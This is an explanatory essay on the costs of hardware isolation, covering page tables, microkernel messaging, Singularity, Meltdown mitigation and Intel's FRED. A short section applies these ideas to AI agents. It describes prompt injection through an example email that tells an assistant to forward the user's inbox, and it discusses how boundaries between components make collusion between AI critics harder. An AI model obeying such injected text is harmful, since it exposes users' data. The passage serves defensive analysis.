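# Hardware that makes isolation cheap, from memory management units to CHERI, and what it suggests for AI components

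## What isolation costs, and where hardware can reduce it

Isolation means preventing one part of a computer system from reading, changing or crashing another except through permitted channels. It lets a word processor crash without taking down the spreadsheet, and it stops a web page from reading the files on its visitor's disk. Software alone can provide some isolation, but most of what people rely on daily depends on processor circuits that check memory accesses as a program runs.

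Programmers have known for decades how to split a large program into isolated parts so that a fault in one part stays there, but few do it. Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 systems in real use. They found that developers of production software, if they divide it at all, still separate it by hand and rely on heavyweight older mechanisms. Researchers have offered several explanations, including poor automation, weak guarantees and slow execution. Much of the problem is the burden a boundary places on the people who would have to build and run it. Hardware can reduce some parts of that burden but not others.

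### A faulty image decoder

A browser shows a picture by passing the compressed file to a decoder, a library that turns it into pixels. Firefox and other browsers use dozens of libraries like this for images, audio, video and fonts. Outside developers maintain them, almost always in C, which does not check whether a write stays inside the memory meant for it.

In September 2023, a flaw came to light in libwebp, a decoder for WebP images. Cloudflare's *Uncovering the Hidden WebP vulnerability* explains that a malformed image could make libwebp write beyond its buffer and so alter sensitive data elsewhere in memory. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found an apparent attempt to use the flaw to install spyware on the iPhone of someone working for a civil society organisation in Washington. Chrome patched the flaw five days after Apple reported it, according to Isosceles'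 *The WebP 0day*. The reporter of the Firefox bug, in Mozilla's *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*, looked at that patch and noted that Firefox seemed to ship the same code.

The harm a flaw like this can do depends on what else the decoder can reach. In an undivided browser, the decoder runs inside the renderer, the process that handles a page's content, and has all of the renderer's access. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which a Gmail user clicks a link to a page on a Google-hosted site, and the page contains a malicious audio file. An attacker who takes over the renderer can read and send mail as that user, and can answer password-reset requests from other sites. If an image decoder could touch only its own memory, an attacker who took it over could at worst change how images look. Narayan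 and colleagues built RLBox, a framework for confining libraries in this way, and tried it on six of Firefox's libraries. They measured nearly every cost of isolation, which makes their decoder a useful example.

A protection domain is a set of code and data that shares one set of access rights, and a compartment is a protection domain inside a single program, such as the confined decoder. A call or message from one domain to another is a domain crossing. Protection can apply in one direction or both. Confining the decoder protects the browser from it, while a vault for cryptographic keys protects the keys from everything else. When neither side trusts the other, both directions need enforcement, and Lefeuvre and colleagues point out that this adds more overhead.

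The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. For the decoder, it includes the processor, the operating system and the tools that build the sandbox. It also includes the checks that Firefox's developers write on whatever the decoder returns, which are easier to overlook. If a captured decoder returns a false length and the browser uses it unchecked to move a pointer, the attacker escapes the sandbox even though every memory access obeyed the rules. Security researchers call a browser in that position a confused deputy.

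Isolation can also leak data without any forbidden access, through timing or another physical effect. Such a leak is called a side channel. For example, two programs on one processor usually share its cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data, so one program can time its own reads and infer what the other has been touching. Narayan and colleagues left side channels out of scope, but Lefeuvre and colleagues argue that they should be counted in the overhead of isolation. Attacks on speculative execution, in which a processor runs ahead on a guess about what comes next, have bypassed page tables (the processor's maps of which memory a program may use), protection keys (quickly switchable labels on that memory) and boundaries enforced only by software. Mitigations for these attacks slow programs down considerably, so overhead figures that omit them are too low.

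### Five costs

Most published comparisons focus on the crossing. On the 4 GHz machine that Narayan and colleagues used, an empty function call took about 0.02 microseconds. The same call took 0.22 microseconds when they confined the library with software fault isolation, which adds instructions to the library's code to keep it inside its region of memory. With the library in a separate process, the call took 0.47 microseconds if the waiting side kept a processor core busy, and 7.4 microseconds if it gave up the core and waited for the operating system to resume it.

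Those fractions of a microsecond add up because Firefox decodes a JPEG one row of pixels at a time and the decoder keeps calling back for more input. A version of Firefox that naively used separate processes took 167% longer to load pages. Careful tuning reduced the slowdown to 13%, and software fault isolation reduced it to 3%.

Checking memory accesses adds a different kind of overhead, because the extra instructions run even in code that never crosses a boundary. In a small JPEG-decoding program, software fault isolation added roughly 22% overhead, which includes some padding of the code as well as the checks. Hardware could reduce the overhead of the checks by comparing an address with a limit while the access is under way.

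Isolation also uses memory, and hardware support for it takes up chip area. Every sandbox needs its own stack and heap, and in the RLBox prototype each also had its own copy of the library's code. That came to 1.6 megabytes per sandbox with software fault isolation and 2.4 with processes. Peak memory use in the renderer rose by 25% and 18% respectively, but only while pages were loading. A separate sandbox for every image would have been safest, but Narayan and colleagues found the overhead prohibitive. Images of the same type from the same source therefore share a sandbox, so a malicious image can still tamper with others in its sandbox.

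Access rights still take up storage when hardware enforces them, and as Lefeuvre and colleagues observe, finer boundaries mean more access rights to store. Buyers also pay for the circuits whether or not their software uses them, and new circuits take years to reach most devices.

Porting is the programming work needed before existing software can use an isolation mechanism. For RLBox, even with good tools, it averaged a little over two days and about 180 lines per library, a 25% increase in the code concerned. RLBox automatically generated 607 lines of connecting code and handled 297 places where pointers needed translating, but programmers had to write the checks on returned values. Although 35 distinct checks of a few lines each covered all 100 places that needed one, this was the hardest part of the job, because a programmer has to know what a sensible answer from the decoder looks like,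 and no processor feature supplies that knowledge.

Finally, a boundary stops parts of a program from sharing data freely. In an ordinary program, the parts work on the same data structures and pass each other pointers. Once a boundary separates them, they can either copy data back and forth, which takes time and fits badly with code written to share data, or keep a common region of memory and accept its hazards.

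These hazards can be subtle, as the JPEG decoder in Firefox shows. Firefox checks the decoder's current row number against the height of the picture, then reads the row number again to decide where to write the pixels. A compromised decoder running in another thread can change the number between the two reads, so that the check passes but Firefox writes the pixels to a location the attacker chose. Lefeuvre and colleagues found that recent work on dividing existing programs has nonetheless moved away from messages and towards shared memory, with a real loss of security. Hardware can help if it controls access finely enough to share one buffer without exposing the memory next to it.

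### Putting numbers on a boundary

Crossings and checked accesses both consume processor time, so one formula can hold them:

f = (r × c + a × k) / F

Here f is the share of one processor core's time lost to isolation, r is the number of crossings per second, c is the number of cycles each crossing takes, a is the number of checked memory accesses per second, k is the number of extra cycles per access, and F is the clock rate in cycles per second.

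If a 3 GHz core spends 400 cycles on each crossing, 100,000 crossings a second use 40 million of its 3 billion cycles, or 1.3%, not counting memory checks. The 400-cycle figure is realistic. *Understanding the Overheads of Hardware and Language-Based IPC Mechanisms* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives 408 cycles on Intel and 475 on Arm for a carefully optimised call between programs that page tables keep apart. A million crossings a second use 13% of the core's cycles, and 7.5 million use all of them. A design that needs ten million a second cannot run on this core, because the crossings alone would take 4 billion cycles every second.

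Memory checks can easily slow a program more than crossings do. If a program makes 500 million checked accesses a second and each check adds a single cycle, the loss is 17%, which is worse than the loss from a million crossings. A mechanism with very fast crossings can therefore still be a poor choice for code that spends most of its time accessing memory, and a decoder that runs for a long time between calls may do better in a separate process.

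The formula also shows two ways to reduce the overhead of crossings. Chip designers can lower c, and software designers can lower r by doing more work per crossing or drawing fewer boundaries. Drawing fewer boundaries gives up some protection.

Lefeuvre and colleagues object to the common practice of ranking mechanisms by switching time alone, because some of the fastest do not provide a safe boundary by themselves. With Intel's protection keys, for instance, any code in the program can execute the instruction that changes the access rights, so something else has to control its use. Figures for c should include the overhead of that control. c is also not really a constant, as the next experiment shows.

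### What remains when the switch is free

To estimate how much hardware could reduce the time a crossing takes, Li and colleagues wrote a crossing by hand in assembly language. In place of a future instruction that would switch domains, they used one that does nothing and takes about one cycle. Timing this crossing, which provides no isolation, measures the other work that a secure crossing would still involve. They timed chains of up to 16 such calls, with each domain calling the next and then returning, over ten million repetitions on Intel servers.

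A crossing still took 111 to 164 cycles, or 327 to 406 if it also had to save the extended registers, the wide ones processors use for floating-point and vector arithmetic. A call between two parts of a program in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects code that could misuse memory, took 1 to 7 cycles.

The remaining cycles go to precautions. An untrusted component may change the registers, the processor's working storage, so the crossing saves their contents beforehand and restores them afterwards, which takes 35 to 71 cycles for the general registers. The component also needs its own stack, because on the caller's stack it could read or overwrite the caller's data. Picking a stack from a pool takes only about 10 cycles, but making sure that two threads never pick the same one takes another 28 to 59. Wiping the general registers, so that no leftover values leak across, takes only 3 cycles,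 but the extended registers take 216 to 242.

Each crossing takes longer in a longer chain. Each domain keeps its stack in a different part of memory, so cache pressure grows as domains are added. When extended registers were used, the instruction that restores them had to wait for the slowest level of cache 71% of the time.

Rust avoids nearly all of this because the compiler has already ruled out the misbehaviour that the precautions guard against. The call can therefore stay on the same stack and handle registers like any ordinary function call.

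| Crossings per second, 3 GHz core | Page-table call today (400 cycles) | Free switch, general registers only (164 cycles) | Rust call (7 cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 1 million | 13% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| 10 million | impossible | 55% | 2.3% |

Compared with the 408 cycles of a page-table call, a switch that took no cycles would save roughly 60 to 70% for code that doesn't touch the extended registers, but very little for code that needs them saved. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different software. Still, chip designers would probably gain little by making the switch faster, since changing a protection key already takes only 20 to 26 cycles and is no longer the bottleneck. Li and colleagues therefore ask for hardware that saves and restores registers more efficiently.

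They also tested how crossings affect a real workload, a chain of four network functions that included a firewall and a load balancer. With one packet per crossing, the version with simulated hardware isolation ran at 54% of the speed of unprotected code, and at 31% when it saved extended registers. With larger batches, up to 32 packets, it caught up with Rust because each crossing took the same time but carried more packets.

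A Rust compartment also has overheads beyond the 1 to 7 cycles for a call. Everything inside the boundary has to be in Rust, so a C image decoder would have to be rewritten, and the compiler joins the trusted computing base. In the network test, Rust code ran 4 to 8% slower than C++. A bare call also does not contain crashes. RedLeaf, an experimental operating system in Rust, checks on every crossing that the component on the other side is still alive and transfers ownership of the data it passes. Its crossings took 16 to 18 cycles, still far below the hardware figure. But Burtsev, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Isolation in Rust*, judged that isolation in Rust required complex and arguably error-prone machinery outside the language, so the extra programming work offsets some of the saving in cycles.

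### Boundaries between AI components

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model produces text, the surrounding software carries out any commands in it, such as opening a file or sending an email, and the results go back to the model. The model works from its context window, which is the text it reads when producing its next output. That window holds the user's instructions alongside any web pages and emails the agent has fetched, and nothing like a page table keeps them apart. Prompt injection is text in the data the model reads that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from the user. For example, an email might contain a line telling an assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Much like the image decoder, the model handles hostile input while holding all the access of the program around it. But the WebP flaw was a bug that a patch removed,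 whereas prompt injection exploits a language model's intended function of acting on text.

Divisions between AI components might also matter for safety more broadly. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that very capable AI could take the form of "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of task-focused systems, instead of one agent with goals of its own. Much of the safety case depends on boundaries. A component cannot pass on information it does not have, so developers can limit the whole system by controlling what enters each component, even if nobody understands the system's internals. They can also test components separately and have independent critics examine each other's answers, and collusion is harder when the critics know different things. These arguments are much weaker if one component can read another's memory or insert instructions into it. Drexler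 also warned that closely coupled services might start to behave like a single agent without anyone intending it, and left the conditions for preventing this to further study. He expected ordinary engineering to produce separate components. Language models have since combined many services in one general system, so developers who want the divisions have to add them deliberately, which requires repeated processing, copied context and programming work.

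## Memory management units and the process

Each program on a laptop usually runs in its own process. A process is a running program together with the memory it may use, and the memory management unit (MMU) is the circuit that enforces its boundary. Nearly every phone, laptop and server has an MMU and uses it on every memory access. No other isolation hardware is as widespread, but people bought MMUs only partly for isolation.

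### A single read from memory

Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the MMU converts into physical ones. It maps memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. For each process, the operating system keeps a page table, which lists the physical page each virtual page maps to and what the process may do with it.

Suppose an image decoder on a PC with Intel's 486, a processor from 1989, reads the byte at virtual address 4,209,168. Dividing the address by the page size, 4,096 bytes, gives virtual page 1,027 and an offset of 2,576 bytes within it. The MMU first looks for page 1,027 in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent translations. If the TLB maps it to physical page 52, the MMU multiplies 52 by 4,096, adds 2,576 and sends address 215,568 to memory.

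If the TLB has no such entry, the MMU reads the page table, which is in memory. A single list of every possible page would need about a million entries per process, most of them empty, so the 486 splits the table into two levels. The first-level table has 1,024 entries, and each can point to a second-level table with another 1,024. To find page 1,027, counting from zero, the MMU reads entry 1 of the first-level table, then entry 3 of the second-level table it points to. This "page walk" therefore takes two extra memory reads. The MMU then stores the result in the TLB for next time. Most 64-bit PCs have four levels, and virtual machines add a second set of tables that makes the walk longer.

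Each entry also holds permission bits, which record whether the page is present in memory, whether the program may write to it and whether ordinary programs may access it at all. If the bits allow the access, it goes ahead. Otherwise, the processor abandons the instruction and jumps to a routine in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This is called a page fault, and it can happen in normal operation. If the page belongs to the process but is currently stored on disk, the kernel fetches it, corrects the entry and restarts the instruction. If the process has no right to the address, the kernel normally ends the process.

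A decoder in its own process therefore cannot read the browser's passwords, because no entry in its page table leads to them.

### Entering the kernel and switching processes

None of this would help if a program could edit its own page table. Processors therefore have at least two modes. In user mode, a program can't use the instructions that control the MMU or access pages marked for the kernel. Kernel mode has neither restriction. To open a file, a program makes a system call, using a special instruction that switches to kernel mode and jumps to an entry point that the kernel, not the program, chose in advance.

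To switch processes, the kernel saves the old process's registers, loads the new one's and points the MMU at a different page table. On the 486, this also emptied the TLB, since the old translations would have been wrong for the new process. The new process then had to refill the TLB through a series of page walks. Sending a message from one process to another therefore involves entering the kernel, changing page tables, leaving the kernel and refilling the TLB. These steps account for most of the few hundred cycles that a well-implemented message transfer takes.

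### Who paid for the MMU

The first IBM PC (1981) and the first Macintosh (1984) had no MMU, so any program could write to any address, including the operating system's own memory. Programs for MS-DOS, the IBM PC's usual operating system, often wrote directly to screen memory because it was faster than going through the operating system. But one faulty pointer could corrupt another program or freeze the whole machine, forcing the user to restart and lose any unsaved work.

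Larger computers had long had MMUs, mainly for demand paging, which keeps the pages in use in memory and the rest on disk, so a program can be bigger than the memory it runs in. *Deconstructing Process Isolation* (Aiken, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2006) reports that MMUs originally made this possible when memories were small, and only later became the default way to isolate processes. MMUs also spare programmers from fitting each program into whatever gap in physical memory is free.

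The two motives were separate at Apple, which adopted virtual memory and protection ten years apart. System 7, released in 1991, used the MMU to make memory seem larger, but applications could still overwrite one another's memory. Most Mac users first got protection between applications with Mac OS X in 2001. PCs followed a similar course. Intel's 286 could enforce memory protection in 1982 and the 386 added paging in 1985, but Windows 95 and 98 still left some shared system memory open to every program so that older software would keep working.

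Desktop users therefore owned the hardware for well over a decade before their operating systems used it fully for isolation. The obstacle was porting, since existing programs depended on access that protection would block. Security and reliability mattered to some buyers from the start, especially on time-sharing machines, where many people ran programs on one computer. On personal computers, though, virtual memory seems to have done more than isolation to bring the MMU into use.

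### Cheaper translations and cheaper switches

The TLB speeds up address translation, but translation still takes time. Aiken and colleagues cite simulations from 1998 in which managing TLB entries took 5 to 10% of execution time, and up to 30% once the researchers counted the effects on other caches and the interrupts involved. Processors have since become better at doing other work during a page walk. In a test that a kernel developer posted to the Linux kernel mailing list (LKML, 2017), a desktop computer compiled the Linux kernel with hundreds of millions of first-level TLB misses per second. Emptying the whole TLB when removing specific entries would have been enough lengthened the compilation by 0.6%, from 875 to 880 seconds.

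Larger pages reduce TLB misses. The 486's TLB had 32 entries of 4 kilobytes each, so it covered 128 kilobytes of memory. Later processors also offer 2-megabyte pages, each of which takes one entry and covers 16 times as much memory as the 486's entire TLB. But larger pages make protection coarser, because one set of permission bits applies to all 2 megabytes. Page tables can separate whole programs, but even 4-kilobyte pages are too coarse to separate the objects inside them. In most of the Java programs for which Aiken and colleagues give figures, the average object is smaller than 50 bytes.

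Address-space identifiers let the processor switch processes without emptying the TLB. The processor labels every TLB entry with the number of the process it belongs to, so the TLB can hold translations for several processes at once. Arm, MIPS and PowerPC chips had this long before PCs did. Intel added its version, process-context identifiers, in 2010, but Linux didn't start using them until late 2017.

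Software could also save a lot of time, as Jochen Liedtke of Germany's national research centre for computer science showed in the 1990s. He was working on microkernels, which are very small kernels that run device drivers and file systems as ordinary processes. A driver crash then doesn't crash the whole system, but reading a file requires several messages between processes. On a 50 MHz 486, a short message in Mach, the best-known microkernel of the time, took about 115 microseconds, or 5,750 cycles. At that rate, 1,000 messages a second would use 11.5% of the processor's time.

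In *Improving IPC by Kernel Design*, Liedtke (1993) first calculated the minimum time the hardware needed to pass a message between processes. The shortest possible sequence was 20 instructions and took 127 cycles, including 107 for the two instructions that enter and leave the kernel. Changing page tables caused at least five TLB misses at 9 cycles each, which raised the minimum to 172 cycles. He set a target of 350 cycles for a real message and achieved 250, or 5 microseconds. A thousand such messages a second would use 0.5% of the processor's time.

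The saving came from many changes. One kernel call could both send a message and wait for the next one, so a request and its reply needed two calls instead of the four in other designs. Liedtke also arranged the kernel's records of running threads so that each message caused three fewer TLB misses. Most microkernels copied longer messages twice, once into the kernel and once out again. Liedtke's kernel, L3, copied a single page-table entry to make the receiver's memory temporarily visible in a part of the sender's address space that only the kernel could use. The kernel could then copy the message just once.

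He rejected the simpler option of a buffer that both processes could write to, partly because the sender could alter a message after the receiver had checked it. The JPEG decoder attack on Firefox exploits the same weakness.

Copying a message took about 20 cycles plus 0.75 cycles per byte, so copying 4 kilobytes took around 3,100 cycles. L3's speed advantage over Mach therefore fell from a factor of 22 for 8-byte messages to a factor of 3 for 4-kilobyte ones.

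Liedtke (1995), in *On µ-Kernel Construction*, found that kernel calls in Mach were slow mainly because of how its kernel was built. Many people at the time believed that microkernels were slow because hardware made switching slow. The simplest possible kernel call took 900 cycles in Mach, though the processor needed only 107 to enter and leave kernel mode. In L3 the whole call took 123 to 180 cycles.

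Once the software was lean, message times depended heavily on the processor. *From L3 to seL4*, a slide deck by Elphinstone and Heiser (2013), lists times for L4, Liedtke's next kernel, of 121 cycles on a Pentium, 86 on a MIPS processor and 45 on an Alpha. *Achieved IPC Performance* (Liedtke and colleagues, 1997) reported that the Pentium version used only 2.3% of the first-level cache, so a message displaced little of the data that programs were using. These times are best cases, because the usual method, as described in Trustworthy Systems' *Microkernel Performance Metrics*, is to run a tight loop with everything needed already in the cache. The same source gives 301 cycles for a later relative, seL4, on a 2013 Intel chip. Over 20 years, the time for a message on Intel hardware fell from 5 microseconds to 0.09, but nearly all of that came from faster clocks, and the number of cycles rose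 slightly.

Even after message passing became fast, Windows and Linux kept most drivers in the kernel, where a bug can bring down the machine. L4's descendants have been used mostly in phone modems and other embedded devices. Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that faulty drivers caused 85% of diagnosed Windows crashes. Faster messages don't reduce the work of moving a driver out of the kernel, which requires rewriting the driver and everything that shares data with it.

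### Singularity, with and without hardware protection

It is hard to tell how much performance an ordinary computer loses to hardware isolation, because there is no similar system without it to compare against. Microsoft Research could make the comparison with Singularity, an experimental operating system written mostly in Sing#, a dialect of C#. Singularity's compiler, like Rust's, rejected code that could misuse memory, and it inserted run-time checks where it couldn't tell in advance. Programs therefore could not reach each other's memory even with the MMU switched off. Microsoft called these programs software-isolated processes.

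They communicated through an area of memory in which each piece of data had exactly one owner. Sending a message passed the receiver a pointer to the data, and the compiler prevented the sender from using the data afterwards. The data did not need to be copied, and neither side could alter a message while the other was checking it.

Aiken and colleagues added conventional hardware protection to this system as an option. They then ran the same software on a 1.8 GHz AMD processor in six configurations, turning on one part of the protection hardware at a time. One test compiled the Singularity kernel, which kept a single large process busy for about 40 seconds. The other read 50,000 files, and each read involved the application, the file system and the disk driver, all in separate processes.

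| Hardware in use | Reading files | Compiling |
|---|---|---|
| None (MMU off) | baseline | baseline |
| Address translation only | +6.3% | about +2.5% |
| Application in its own address space | +18.9% | about +2.5% |
| Application also in user mode, as in Windows or Linux | +33.0% | about +2.5% |
| Every driver and system process also separate, as in a microkernel | +37.7% | about +2.5% |

The published overhead of 25 to 33% comes from the file test with conventional protection. It is 33% compared with a machine with no MMU and 25% compared with one that already translates addresses for other reasons. Software isolation added much less overhead. Removing the run-time checks that the safe language requires reduced cycles by 4.7% in the file test and 4.5% in the compiler.

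Once address translation was on, isolating the compiler added almost no overhead, because it rarely communicated with anything else. An owner who wanted virtual memory anyway would have got isolation for this kind of work with little further slowdown. Isolation adds more overhead to programs that constantly call on other processes. In the file test, separate address spaces multiplied the cache misses from TLB refills almost sixfold. User mode raised the time for a simple kernel call from 80 cycles to 304.

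Hardware isolation also slowed memory allocation and process creation. Allocating a page of memory took 385 cycles with the MMU off and 1,876 with it on, because the kernel then had to find a free virtual address and a free physical page and record the link between them. Creating a process took more than twice as long with conventional hardware protection as with none.

Gernot Heiser, a microkernel researcher who had worked on L4, objected in 2008 on the blog microkerneldude that safe languages also slow programs down. Run-time checks and garbage collection, the automatic clearing away of data a program no longer needs, slow all code, while hardware protection takes more time per crossing but slows only programs that cross. He treated the 4.7% as a minimum, because the collector had probably still been running when Microsoft measured it. The compiling test supports him, since the language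 checks took more time there than hardware protection did. Every configuration in the experiment ran with the checks and the collector on, so the table doesn't show how much time either took.

Heiser also complained that Microsoft had compared Singularity with Windows, Linux and FreeBSD but never with L4. On similar AMD processors, a message took 230 cycles in L4 with full hardware protection and 803 in Singularity without it. This gap may be exaggerated, because Aiken and colleagues timed messages out and back, whereas L4 figures usually count one direction. If Heiser's numbers were measured in these ways, L4's lead is less than twofold. His objection to the choice of systems holds either way. A one-byte message between hardware-isolated processes in Singularity took around 10,000 cycles, roughly ten times as long as one between software-isolated processes, while a similar exchange in Linux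 took 5,797. Some of the 33% therefore probably reflects Singularity's own message code, which had to copy data between address spaces, and a kernel as lean as L4 would have lost less.

Aiken and colleagues kept page tables as a second line of defence, to use where the risk justified it, because they can catch errors in the software that isolation relied on. As with Rust, the trusted computing base included the compiler, and theirs was a large optimising one that might well contain bugs. Software isolation also relied on a garbage collector and other low-level code that the language could not check. An administrator could leave a trusted driver in the kernel's address space and put an unfamiliar program in a separate one. The team expected the hardware to become less necessary as methods for proving such code correct improved.

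Unlike page tables, safe languages also stop a buffer overrun inside a process, such as the one in the WebP decoder, before it corrupts anything. But existing C code would have needed rewriting, as with Rust, and Microsoft never made Singularity into a product.

### Meltdown

Operating systems, including Singularity, used to save time on system calls by placing the kernel's memory in every process's page table. Permission bits blocked access to those pages in user mode, but the kernel could handle a call without switching page tables.

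In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, an attack that worked on most Intel processors because they checked memory permissions too late. During speculative execution, a program reads a forbidden byte of kernel memory and uses its value to choose one of 256 places in its own memory to touch. The processor then detects the violation and cancels both steps, but the place the program touched is now in the cache. The program times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the byte. By repeating this, the program can read kernel memory, which can include other users' data, even if the kernel has no bugs. Spectre, a related family of attacks disclosed at the same time, led browser makers to reconsider which web pages could share a process.

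The remedy was to put most of the kernel out of the program's reach. Linux now keeps two sets of page tables for each process on affected machines, as *Page Table Isolation (PTI)* in the Linux kernel documentation explains. The user-mode set contains the program and only the small part of the kernel needed to enter and leave kernel mode. The kernel switches to a full set on entry and switches back on exit. The full set marks the program's own pages as non-executable, so if the kernel fails to switch back, the program crashes immediately instead of running with the kernel exposed.

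Each switch takes about a hundred cycles, and every system call and interrupt needs two. A 3 GHz core making a million system calls a second therefore spends 6.7% of its time on these switches, or 0.7% at 100,000 calls a second. The memory overhead is small, at 4 kilobytes per process plus about 2 megabytes for the system. Without process-context identifiers, each switch also empties the TLB, so the processor has to reload the program's translations after every system call. Linux had begun using these identifiers only months earlier.

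Measured slowdowns varied with the workload. The encyclopedia article *Kernel page-table isolation* reports a 5% slowdown for compiling the Linux kernel and 6 to 7% for another program. A process that mostly computes slows only slightly, for the same reason that hardware protection barely slowed Singularity's compiler.

Most of this loss was temporary. AMD's processors did not have the flaw, and Intel began selling corrected ones within about a year. The corrected processors no longer let later instructions use the forbidden value, and they set a status bit that identifies them as safe, so Linux leaves page-table isolation off on them by default. People with older machines had to accept either the slowdown or the risk of switching off the protection at startup.

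### A faster way into the kernel

Entering the kernel is slow on PCs, even with corrected processors. Heiser wrote in 2008 that it took one cycle on Intel's Itanium, a dozen or so on well-designed simpler processors and many hundreds on x86, the design family Intel and AMD use in PCs. Part of the reason is the interrupt descriptor table, which dates from the 286. When an interrupt or fault occurs, the processor has to read and interpret this table and others to locate the code that handles it, and the Xen documentation's *FRED* identifies this as a bottleneck.

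Intel's replacement is Flexible Return and Event Delivery, or FRED. The processor goes to an entry point in the kernel, where software works out which routine should handle the event. FRED also saves the program's state and sets up the kernel's in one indivisible step, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Flexible Return and Event Delivery (FRED)*. Under the older scheme, another event could arrive when the kernel was only partly set up, and kernel developers had to write special code for each such case. Mistakes in that code have led to crashes and to attacks in which programs gained kernel privileges, so FRED should make the boundary more reliable as well as faster.

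The first processors with FRED, Intel's Core Ultra 300 series (Panther Lake), went on sale in laptops in 2026. HWCooling's *Performance boost for Intel CPUs* reports tests by the Linux news site Phoronix with FRED on and off. With FRED on, the SQLite database ran 3 to 4% faster, the PostgreSQL database up to 48% faster, and a disk benchmark up to 79% faster. The two larger figures are the best results from programs that enter the kernel constantly, often to handle interrupts from a fast disk. Browsers and games are unlikely to run much faster.

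Linux has supported FRED since version 6.9 but left it off by default while Intel's engineers waited for the hardware to go on sale so they could measure the benefit. Soon after the tests appeared, one of the engineers proposed turning it on. Phoronix's *Linux 7.1 Is A Big Win For Intel Panther Lake* confirms that version 7.1 enables it by default. The change was quick partly because it affects only the kernel, and applications benefit without being ported.

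AMD and Intel have agreed to make FRED standard in future x86 chips, as CRN's *Intel, AMD Detail x86 Improvements To Standardize New Features In Future Chips* reported in 2025. FRED also appears in documents on AMD's website that PC Gamer believes describe Zen 6, the company's next design. AMD planned to launch its largest server chip of that generation in the last quarter of 2026 and the rest of the range by some point in 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*. Most PCs and servers in use at the end of 2026 therefore still enter the kernel through the table that Intel designed for the 286.

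## Two process boundaries that moved: Windows NT graphics and Chrome's Site Isolation

In 1996, Microsoft moved the code that draws windows on the screen out of a separate process and into the kernel of Windows NT. In 2018, Google added process boundaries to its Chrome browser by giving each website its own process. Both companies used the same kind of hardware, an MMU with page tables and two processor modes. The overhead of a process boundary explains only part of why Microsoft removed one and Google added them.

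### Windows NT 4.0

Windows NT, which Microsoft built for business desktops and servers, protected the system's memory from applications more strictly than Windows 95 did. Up to version 3.51, a process named CSRSS contained the window manager, which handles input and arranges windows, and the Graphics Device Interface (GDI), which draws text, lines and pictures.

To draw, a program had to send a request to CSRSS and wait. Microsoft's *MS Windows NT Kernel-mode User and GDI White Paper*, written before NT 4.0's release, describes several measures that already sped this up. Each program thread had a partner thread waiting in CSRSS, so the kernel could switch between the two without using its scheduler. GDI sent drawing calls in batches, and large items such as bitmaps went through shared memory. A crossing between the two processes still took 60 to 70 microseconds on a 100 MHz Pentium, while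 entering the kernel took 4 to 5.

NT 4.0 put the window manager, GDI and the graphics drivers in the kernel, so a drawing call became an ordinary system call. Microsoft reported that PowerPoint displayed information 15 to 20% faster, and that a pinball game that had been virtually unplayable on NT 3.51 ran about as well as on Windows 95. Dropping the shared buffers and the code around them saved between 256 kilobytes and 1 megabyte of memory, when many PCs had 16 megabytes.

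Crossings may not account for the whole speed-up. Microsoft wrote that normal use could involve hundreds of graphics calls a second. At 65 microseconds each, 500 crossings a second take 3.3% of the processor's time. PowerPoint would have needed more than 2,000 crossings a second for the time saved on them alone to make it 15% faster. Either it used graphics unusually heavily or the move saved other work too, such as packing requests into buffers.

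The hardware caused only a small part of the delay. At 100 MHz, 60 to 70 microseconds is 6,000 to 7,000 cycles. Liedtke's L3 kernel had already passed short messages in 250 cycles, so a request and its reply would have taken about 500, roughly as long as entering the NT kernel. The comparison favors L3, because CSRSS also had to unpack and check each request, but a leaner message path could probably have removed much of the delay without moving the process boundary. Microsoft disagreed. After three years of tuning, it considered the separate process as fast as it could get, and it dismissed pure microkernels as too slow to be commercially practical.

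NT 4.0 adopted the Windows 95 interface, and Microsoft also expected customers to compare the two systems on the desktop. The company predicted that NT 4.0 overall would be about as fast as its predecessor and need about as much memory, because the new interface and other features would use up most of the savings.

Existing applications ran unchanged. Hardware makers had to port and rebuild every graphics driver, but Microsoft estimated that this would take an experienced developer a few hours.

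Microsoft argued that the move made the system no less reliable, because NT 3.51 shut down anyway if CSRSS failed. That is a fair point about crashes, but it doesn't cover attacks. An attacker who took over CSRSS controlled a powerful process, but page tables still kept that process out of the kernel's memory, whereas an attacker who takes over kernel code can read and change everything. The white paper acknowledges that graphics code could now overwrite other parts of the kernel, but discusses this only as something that might happen by accident. Its only sentence on security says the move makes no difference.

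### Win32k after the move

The graphics code in the kernel became known as Win32k, and attackers found it very useful. Typically, an attacker starts from a program with few privileges, such as a compromised browser process, and uses a Win32k flaw to gain control of the whole machine.

Many of the flaws involve callbacks. Win32k sometimes has to pause mid-operation to run code in the application, for instance to notify it of an event. During the pause, the application can destroy or alter the window Win32k is working on. Redmond Magazine (2011) reported findings by the security researcher Tarjei Mandt that Win32k released its lock before the callback and did not check well enough for changes afterwards. The JPEG decoder attack on Firefox relies on a similar oversight. Microsoft patched 30 flaws in Windows kernel-mode drivers in April 2011 alone.

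Google's Project Zero team counts zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Stone (2020) found that six of the 11 Microsoft zero-days detected in 2019 were in Win32k, though none of the six attacks appeared to target the latest Windows 10. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) reports that Win32k's share of the zero-days in Windows itself had fallen from 75% to 20% by 2021. Stone attributes the fall to Microsoft's work on locking down Win32k in Windows 10 and to the retirement of older versions. Both of the 2021 flaws still involved callbacks, and the first zero-day detected in 2022 bypassed the patch for one of them. These counts include only detected attacks. *Win32k Attack Surface Deep-Dive*, a security researcher's catalogue, lists new flaws up to 2026, including one from 2025 that attackers exploited.

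The move increased what an attacker could gain from each of these bugs, though many of them might have existed even if the code had stayed in CSRSS.

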